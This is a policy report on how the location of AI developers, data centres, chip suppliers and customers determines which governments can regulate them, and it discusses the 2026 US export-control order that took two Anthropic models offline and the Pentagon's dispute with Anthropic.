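# How the location of AI firms limits which governments can regulate them

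## Legal authority and practical leverage

Frontier developers are the small number of companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability of the time. Almost all of them have their headquarters in the United States, like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or in China, like Moonshot AI and Alibaba. People use their models nearly everywhere, so most governments that want influence over the technology have to deal with foreign firms.

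A government's power over an AI firm depends heavily on where the firm keeps its people, machines and money. Norwegian inspectors can enter a firm's office in Oslo, but they need the United States' agreement to enter one in San Francisco. Norway's parliament can still pass a law that covers what the San Francisco office does. Many parliaments have passed such extraterritorial laws, which apply to conduct or firms outside the lawmaker's territory. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers foreign developers who sell in Europe.

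Legal authority is the right to regulate a firm, and leverage is the practical ability to change what the firm does. A country can have authority over a foreign chatbot but no leverage if the developer has no office or bank account there and would not much mind losing its customers there. A country can also have leverage without authority. Dutch law does not govern how OpenAI trains its models, but the leading chip factories depend on lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch government decides which foreign factories may buy these machines.

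A government's leverage over a firm can also affect many people the government did not mean to target. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that companies and public agencies in countries allied to the United States lost access without notice and had no way to seek redress under their contracts.

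The question for every other government is who can compel a developer to act, and at which step in making and selling a model.

### How a model is made and sold

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development and deployment. Development begins with design, when engineers choose the structure of a neural network and the data it will learn from. During training, software feeds the network enormous quantities of text and other data, checks its predictions against the actual data, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next predictions slightly better. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together, typically in a large data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. The developer then refines the model, for instance by having people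 rate its answers and training it further on the ratings.

A trained AI model is a file. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, the model would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

Running a model is called inference. The developer loads copies of the model's weights onto chips in data centres, sometimes in several countries. A customer types a question into an app, or another company's software sends one through a programming interface (API), and the answer comes back over the internet. Customers don't receive the weights unless the model is open-weight, in which case the developer publishes them and anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model.

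Regulators are particularly interested in compute, the processing power used for training and inference, because it depends on physical hardware. Large clusters of AI chips are easy to detect, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and sellers can refuse to supply the chips. A few firms also dominate key stages of chip production. Data, algorithms and trained weights are much harder to withhold because they are so easy to copy.

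A state's options for regulating an AI system change at each stage. Before training, it can withhold chips, electricity or a building permit. Once the weights exist, confiscating one copy leaves every other copy working, so officials have to act against the people who hold the copies. Inference requires hardware at a physical location, so officials can target the equipment again. When the product is sold, they can target customers, payments and usually an app store.

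### Making rules, judging cases and enforcing

In international law, jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, things and events. Lawyers divide it into parts because different rules govern each one. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes its definitions of these parts from the Restatement (Fourth), the American Law Institute's influential 2018 summary of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to particular people or things, chiefly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to "compel compliance with law".

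Suppose a country requires AI developers to report serious accidents. Its parliament prescribes the rule by passing the law. Its courts adjudicate by deciding whether a developer broke it. Its officials enforce it by searching the developer's office for the missing report, freezing the developer's bank account or arresting a director.

A state can make laws that apply abroad, but it normally cannot enforce them outside its own territory. This limit is widely accepted. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), written jointly by Chinese and European lawyers, holds that a state may enforce its law on another state's territory only with that state's consent, even if it has the right to make laws that apply there.

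The Permanent Court of International Justice set out both halves of the doctrine in 1927, after the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas in August 1926 and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, France objected, and the court sided with Turkey. It held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without a rule that permits it, but that a state acting at home has wide freedom to apply its laws to events abroad. Only the first rule has lasted. Serdy (2026) writes that the judgment now meets "near-universal disapproval", and van Benthem and colleagues conclude from state practice that a government regulating foreigners abroad must show some link between itself and the conduct.

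The ban on enforcement abroad has weakened slightly for computer searches. Norwegian investigators who suspected the music service Tidal of inflating its listening figures searched its premises in Norway and downloaded source code from a server in the United States. Norway's Supreme Court found no breach of American sovereignty. But the investigators used login details supplied by the company, which was Norwegian and had employees in the country. The case would have been much harder if the target had been a developer with no staff in Norway.

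AI regulators usually have less power over foreign developers than their laws suggest. An agency can fine a developer a billion euros, but if the developer has no assets in the agency's jurisdiction, the agency must ask another country's courts to collect the fine. Courts generally do not collect foreign governments' penalties without a treaty or similar arrangement.

### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

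The link a state needs to make a rule usually takes one of a few recognised forms. The 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, which preceded the summary Ryngaert discusses, lists territory, nationality and effects, along with a narrower ground for foreigners' acts against the state's security.

Territory is the simplest basis for legal authority. A country can limit the electricity that a data centre on its soil consumes, whoever owns the building. Its territorial authority also covers acts that begin abroad and finish inside the country, such as a foreign firm's sale of a chatbot subscription to a local resident.

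A state can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, based on their nationality. Under the US CLOUD Act, for example, American agencies can order American internet providers to hand over data they possess or control, even if it is stored overseas.

Effects are the most contentious ground for jurisdiction because the conduct itself happens entirely elsewhere. In 2006 and 2007, the American chipmaker Intel made agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, about processors for delivery in China. The European Commission applied EU competition law to the agreements, treating them as part of a wider plan to keep chips made by Intel's rival AMD out of Lenovo notebooks, including those sold in Europe. Intel replied that it had not sold Lenovo anything in Europe and that few products were involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments in *Case C-413/14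 P* (2017). It held that EU law applies when it is foreseeable that conduct will have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and that courts must consider a firm's conduct as a whole instead of deal by deal.

In the wider dispute, the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 and issued another decision in 2023. The lower EU court upheld the 2023 decision but cut the fine by about €140 million (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1129/23*, 2025). Intel challenged both decisions in the EU's own courts, which it had every reason to do because it has premises and a large business in Europe.

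The reach of the effects ground beyond competition law is less clear. Van Benthem and colleagues find that it is widely accepted in economic fields such as antitrust and securities, but that there are doubts about it elsewhere. They also note that no one has settled how large an effect must be, which is a problem online, where almost anything can be said to affect almost everything else. A country that wanted to regulate the training of a foreign model because the model might one day cause harm within its borders would be relying on the weakest part of the doctrine, whereas it could rely on territory to regulate the model's sale to its residents.

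These grounds often overlap. One data centre may fall under the jurisdiction of the country where it stands, the country where its operator has its headquarters and the countries whose residents' data it holds. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation and adds that a legal claim does not amount to control, which depends on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing agreements between states.

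International law does little to settle the competing claims. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to reinsurers in the United Kingdom although British law already regulated them. The 1987 Restatement described a duty to weigh the other state's interests before regulating, but the 2018 version treats this only as a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert thinks general principles such as non-intervention still impose some restraint, but he agrees that state practice does not support the duty as a binding custom. Several governments can therefore lawfully give the same developer conflicting instructions, and the developer will tend to follow the one that can hurt it most.

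### Home, host, supplier and market

A state can be in a position to hurt a developer, or to help it, in four main ways.

A developer's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. That government's police and courts can normally reach the company's executives, most of its engineers and its main bank accounts, and very often the model weights. It can demand documents, forbid a release, require a test or prosecute someone who refuses, at every step from design to sale. Its authority over its own nationals also extends to the company's activities abroad. The June 2026 directive used export controls, which are rules that require government permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. These powers do little for other countries if the home government does not wish to act. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and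 China "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states".

A government that hosts a data centre can inspect the building, cut its power, seize the servers or attach conditions to its operating licence. These powers can stop training or inference at that site, but a developer with spare capacity elsewhere can load another copy of the weights and continue there.

The company running a data centre may also be foreign. Richardson and colleagues compiled 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value. The figure is rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, investment is used as a proxy for computing capacity, and projects with 36% of the value had no identifiable operator. Still, a good deal of the computing capacity in other countries is subject to US as well as host-country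 authority.

Supplier countries make something essential to producing AI chips. They have none of the developer's assets to seize, but they can refuse the next shipment or attach conditions to it. This leverage is strongest before a training run and has little effect on models that already exist or chips already delivered. Engineers have proposed building remote shut-off or location locks into the chips, which would extend the supplier's control past delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that such controls would concentrate power in a few chip-producing states, at present chiefly the United States, and that importing countries will resist them.

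A market regulator's power over a firm comes from the firm's customers or users in its territory. It can forbid sales, order app stores and internet providers to block a service, and seize whatever local assets the firm has. *Beyond Training* (2026) sets out what a regulator can require at the inference step, including identity checks on API customers, filters on a model's output, limits on the rate of use and an off-switch. According to the paper, these tools bind a foreign provider only if it sells into the territory or operates there, and they do not reach a state that runs a model on its own machines.

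A government whose leverage comes from access to its market also has limited power over developers. If complying costs a developer more than the market is worth, the developer can leave, and the country's own citizens lose the service. Governments with large, rich markets can therefore demand a lot, while a small country's rules may lead developers not to offer their products there.

A country can hold several of these positions at once. The United States is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, hosts data centres they use, leads in chip design and is a very large market for them. Most other countries deal with these companies only as customers, though some also have a data centre or part of the chip supply chain to bargain with.

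## Where developers, chips and customers are

How much power each of these positions gives a government depends on how many developers have their headquarters in its country, how many of the world's AI chips are there, and how much its residents spend on AI. Researchers count models and trace chips with some success, but customers are harder to locate, partly because developers also sell through cloud companies. A bank in Seoul, for example, may buy an American model from Amazon and never deal with the company that trained it.

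### Developers

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. The list comes from Epoch AI, an AI research organisation whose staff choose models for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations. The index credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice.

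A much-cited university model can count as notable without being near the frontier, and a company that releases many versions has a higher total than one that releases a single stronger model. The totals by company are a better guide to who the frontier developers are. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5. The four American companies among these made 43 of the year's 95 notable models. LG AI Research made four of South Korea's five.

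The index's single British entry understates Britain's leverage over AI firms. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its head office in London, but the index counts its work under Google in the company totals. British officials could enter that office and question the researchers there, even though Google is an American company.

Most American developers have their headquarters in or near San Francisco. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives an address on Market Street in the city. OpenAI is also in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are nearby in Mountain View and Menlo Park. The main exception is xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, a company based in Texas. Like many large American companies, Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs matters such as its directors' duties, but most of what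 an inspector would want to see is in California. Chinese developers are more spread out, with Alibaba and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, Moonshot AI and ByteDance in Beijing, and MiniMax in Shanghai.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the number of weights, the size of the training data or the length of the training run for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI. Governments other than a developer's own mostly have to rely on estimates of these figures by groups such as Epoch AI.

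### Chips by location

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of simple low-precision calculations a chip can do each second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the quantity of chips. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion is rough because a chip's real speed depends on the job. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were in operation.

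Chip sellers' accounts do not reliably show where the chips went. Nvidia reports its sales by the customer's billing location, which may be far from the data centre. In 2025 the technology site Notebookcheck pointed out that one quarter's shipments to Malaysia came to about 13% of Nvidia's sales, a share that American securities rules would normally require the company to list separately in its accounts.

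Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips are, and added the chips that countries make for themselves, which matters most for China. Its *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Customs records can miss a chip's final location, since it may move on, legally or otherwise, after crossing the first border.

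*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) made an older estimate by a different method. It catalogued individual large machines and found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. The catalogue covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity and probably missed more in China than elsewhere. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who worked with Epoch AI data on clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The two methods have different gaps, but both put nearly three-quarters of AI compute in the United States, so that figure is fairly reliable, while China's share is less certain.

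Europe's share of AI compute is even less certain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts it at roughly 5%, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. The 5% is an assumption, and it covers the whole continent, including the United Kingdom and Norway, so the European Union's share must be smaller. The forecasters also listed European AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts, and they expect these to total about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year. Much of Europe's capacity is in the Nordic countries, two of which, Norway and Iceland, are outside the EU.

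If the estimates for the United States, China and Europe are about right, the rest of the world, including the Gulf, South-East Asia, Japan, India and Canada, has roughly 13% of AI compute.

Counts of data centres are a poor guide to where AI compute is, because a building full of company email servers and a giant AI campus each count as one. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. The American total is 45% of the world's, according to research by the insurer Allianz Trade reported in the finance magazine The Asset, while the American share of AI compute is 72%. Germany has more data centres than China, although China has about twice as much AI compute as all of Europe. AI sites also vary widely in size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity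 of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. A government that judged its leverage as a host by the number of its data centres could greatly overestimate it.

The map may change by 2031. Europe 2031 adds up the announced projects of a gigawatt or more in six countries outside the United States, China and Europe, and reaches almost 24 gigawatts:

- The United Arab Emirates plans a single campus of 5 gigawatts.
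- India has announced projects totalling 5 gigawatts.
- South Korea has announced 4 gigawatts.
- Canada has announced 3.6 gigawatts.
- Saudi Arabia has announced 3.5 gigawatts.
- Brazil has announced 2.5 gigawatts.

Developers may never build some of these sites. The forecasters still expect the United States to have a little under 70% of the world's AI compute in 2031, because it is building quickly too.

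### Chips by owner and by user

At the end of 2025, five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, mostly in chips it designed itself. These figures are based on estimates of each manufacturer's sales, which Epoch AI divides among buyers using company accounts, analysts' reports and the size of known data centres. The estimates are highly uncertain, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for Google's own chips.

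The 71% that these five companies own and the 72% that is in the United States are close only by coincidence. They keep some of their chips abroad, while other owners, such as SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave, have many chips in the United States. American companies as a group must therefore own more than 71%. Richardson and colleagues' count of American-run data centre projects abroad fits with this.

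The location and ownership of chips can give power to different governments. Suppose an American cloud company owns servers in Malaysia and rents them to a developer in Beijing. Malaysia can cut off the building's electricity. The United States can order the owner to end the contract. China can give orders to the developer but has no authority over the servers. A map by location would place these chips in Malaysia and a map by owner would place them in the United States, and neither would show that a Chinese company was using them.

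China's share therefore depends heavily on the measure. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute in H100-equivalents. The same holdings make up 11.5% when measured by electrical power, as Europe 2031 notes, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. The 5% also leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for those would raise it to about 8%, closer to the 10% in the customs-based estimate. None of these figures includes computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. American export rules generally allow such rentals, with some restrictions on users and uses, according to Epoch AI.

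Most American frontier developers also rent their chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended share filing lists $895.4 billion of commitments to buy compute. Only xAI, before SpaceX bought it, owned most of the chips it used.

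OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's best guess. The hyperscalers use the chips they do not rent to these developers to serve other cloud customers, train their own models and run services such as search and advertising. Google and Meta do not publish how much computing their advertising and recommendation systems use.

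Foreign governments can also exert influence through the companies that rent computing capacity to AI firms. Microsoft may well have a data centre, staff and large government contracts in a country where OpenAI has no servers. Officials there could press Microsoft over the models it sells through its local cloud service, but they would have little say over what OpenAI does with Microsoft's machines in Wisconsin.

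### Customers

In September 2025, Anthropic announced that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States. Malay Mail (2025) reported that people in South Korea, Australia and Singapore used Claude more per head than Americans did. Anthropic planned to triple its workforce abroad that year and announced its first Asian office, in Tokyo. Its European customers include the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Governments can more easily regulate a developer that has staff and offices in their countries as well as customers.

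A firm's users and its revenue can be concentrated in different countries, however. Many consumers pay nothing, and Anthropic's growth has come mostly from companies, as MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* points out. Anthropic could have four-fifths of its consumer use abroad and still earn most of its money from American businesses. A market regulator's leverage depends mainly on where the revenue comes from.

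Even a small market can bring in enough revenue that many developers would accept a lot of paperwork to sell there. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a country that accounted for 1% of it would have provided $170 million in those three months.

But the threat of losing a market is weaker when chips are scarce. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the same quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, which suggests that its long-term contracts did not provide enough compute to meet demand. A developer short of chips can leave one country and use the chips that served it for customers elsewhere, so it loses less than the revenue from that country, perhaps much less.

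The research company Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Google's Gemini and 5.4% Claude, according to MediaPost. American regulators can therefore point to a large domestic audience when they deal with OpenAI and Google, in addition to using their power as the home government.

Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese developers have AI revenue equal to about 10% of that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Their income comes from consumer apps, access to their models, projects for companies and governments, licence fees, and the extra cloud and advertising business that AI brings in. Revenue is a poor guide to how many foreigners use their models, since anyone can download the open-weight ones for free. The leading American developers have little business to lose in China, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services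 on the mainland.

### Suppliers, and the four positions together

Chip production is spread across more countries than AI development is. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan, though it began production at a US site in 2025. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain.

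A country can have a place in the AI supply chain through its companies or through the factories on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 elements and record which countries have a position in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but production on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through activities on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control. Switzerland can give orders to a Swiss company's directors but not to its foreign factory. Vietnam can close a foreign-owned factory but cannot make the owner build another.

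The table below compares nine jurisdictions on the four positions. The Netherlands is listed separately from the EU because the Dutch government decides on export licences for ASML's machines, while the EU makes the main rules for selling AI models in the Netherlands. The gigawatt figures are for announced projects. Population is only a rough guide to market size because spending per person varies so much.

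| Jurisdiction | Home of developers | Host of data centres | Supplier for AI chips | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX; 50 notable models in 2025 | 72% of AI compute sold since 2022 | Nvidia's chip designs, Micron's memory | About 340 million people |
| China | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI; 30 notable models | About 10% of AI compute | Rare earths; Huawei's chips for its own market | About 1.4 billion people, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell on the mainland |
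| European Union | One notable model, from France | Under 5% of AI compute | ASML and other equipment makers | About 450 million people under one AI law |
| United Kingdom | One notable model; head office of Google DeepMind | Part of Europe's 5%; 523 data centres of all kinds | Arm's processor designs | About 70 million people |
| Gulf states | No frontier developer | 8.5 gigawatts announced in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Nothing essential | About 60 million people |
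| Taiwan | No frontier developer | Small | TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip | About 23 million people |
| Netherlands | No frontier developer | 298 data centres of all kinds | ASML's lithography machines | About 18 million people, inside the EU market |
| South Korea | LG AI Research; 5 notable models | 4 gigawatts announced | SK Hynix's and Samsung's memory | About 52 million people, with heavier Claude use per head than in the United States |
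| India | No frontier developer | 5 gigawatts announced | Nothing essential | About 1.45 billion people |

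## What a home government can order its developers to do

A home government can reach a developer's staff, bank accounts and model weights without another country's help. The law is less clear on what it can order the developer to do, and American officials, judges and lawyers argued about this for most of 2026. The argument centred on Anthropic, which fell out with the Pentagon over a contract in February and had to switch off its two best models in June.

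### The order of 12 June 2026

Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it only to a limited group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

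Within three days, officials wanted the model withdrawn. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing capacity, had reported a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the administration's side through David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) reports that a senior official told Politico the administration had turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with the company.

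In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger, writing that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The government gave Anthropic its evidence only orally, so outsiders had little to judge by.

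Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before the company exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered a bank in Paris, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers in San Francisco. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

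Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

The government lifted its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the partners were American. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

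In return, Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on protocols, standards and releases for the models, Lutnick wrote, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, Cybersecurity News (2026) reports. The models had been offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane.

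### Export law and the line between Americans and foreigners

Lutnick acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which set out which American goods, software and technology need an export licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS normally publishes its controls, but it can also tell a single company by private letter that a certain kind of export now needs a licence. This "is informed" letter takes effect immediately.

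BIS has sent such letters fairly often to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the June letter as a familiar type of order but unprecedented in breadth, because it covered every foreign person in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the order: a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of listed countries such as China and Russia, and a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim power before. Neither ground fits the order neatly. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, while the order applied equally to Canadians and Germans. Four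 members of Congress from both parties asked whether Lutnick had skipped the consultation and public notice that the statute requires for interim controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, an American firm that shows controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer in Texas is legally exporting the code to Brazil. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the rule does not restrict what the firm shows them.

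The hard question is whether someone who types a question into a chatbot receives an export at all. The user gets an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. Lawyers have suggested three things that the Commerce Department might be controlling:

- **The weights.** Rozenshtein calls these the cleanest fit, because they are the technology itself. But since users never receive them, a control on the weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to repair a faulty safeguard.
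- **The answers.** Export law covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer could contain some, such as instructions for a cyberweapon. This might justify blocking certain answers. It is a weaker basis for blocking a model that mostly helps people with spreadsheets and emails, and Lutnick's letter named the models and no particular kind of answer.
- **Access to the running model.** The letter seems to have rested on this reading, and it has the least support in earlier practice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already could.

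The government's best argument is that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. If enough access makes this possible, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. With a lot of effort, engineers can reconstruct source code from the compiled program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled programs. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing a compiled program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

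Most published legal arguments are against the Commerce Department on this point. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and was guessing at its legal basis.

No court settled the matter while the order was in force. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, which made the request largely moot.

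### Whether the order was a "kill switch" against Europe

European politicians from rival parties interpreted the order similarly. The French MP Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a "kill switch" that Washington could use against Europe. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". In Britain, the MP and former armed forces minister Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. The EU lost access to Mythos within days of negotiating it.

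Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, disagrees, although he had argued part of the European case himself. He thinks the administration wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, including Americans, and chose export controls because it had no other quick way to do it. In his view, the order singled out foreign persons only because export controls work that way. Press reports support him on one important fact, which is that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users.

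His argument depends on the claim that no American statute clearly allowed a domestic shutdown, and he goes through the candidates.

US export law can restrict foreigners' access to technology, but it gives the government no obvious power over an American using an American model at home. Similarly, in the 1990s the government restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans remained free to use it.

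The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions, requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. It also exempts "informational materials", which might well include a service that generates text.

The Defense Production Act lets the US government direct the use of materials and services and require companies to fill its orders first. It is designed for getting things made and is poorly suited to taking a product off the market.

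American law also has no software equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration's power to keep a drug off the market. Christakis adds that the White House had just set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models, which suggests that its lawyers did not think it could require testing.

He acknowledges that lawyers may find other theories, so his claim is only about what was clear and ready to use in June. He is persuasive on that narrower claim.

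Christakis's conclusion about Europe may not hold for a later order. If developers start checking the nationality of their users, the next order of this kind could leave Americans with the model and cut off everyone else. This already happened on a small scale after the partial release of 26 June, when, for four days, selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 and cyberdefenders in allied countries could not. He is probably right about the motive in June, but a hospital in Lyon that loses a model has the same problem whatever the motive.

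Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. Christakis points out that the order did nothing about an American cybercriminal but shut out a French engineer defending a power grid.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label

The United States government also buys a lot of AI, and it tried to pressure Anthropic with its purchasing power before it used export law. The dispute began with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The facts come mostly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

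In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

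On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation for companies whose products might let an adversary spy on or sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

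Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Chatham House says no American company had received the label before.

Hegseth relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to go to two courts, which disagreed.

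The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had acted without first giving it a hearing. The only official justification was a four-page memorandum that the department wrote after two of the three measures had been taken. Government lawyers had also dropped their main factual claim, that Anthropic kept secret access to its models inside military systems. The judge accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings went beyond what the statute allowed.

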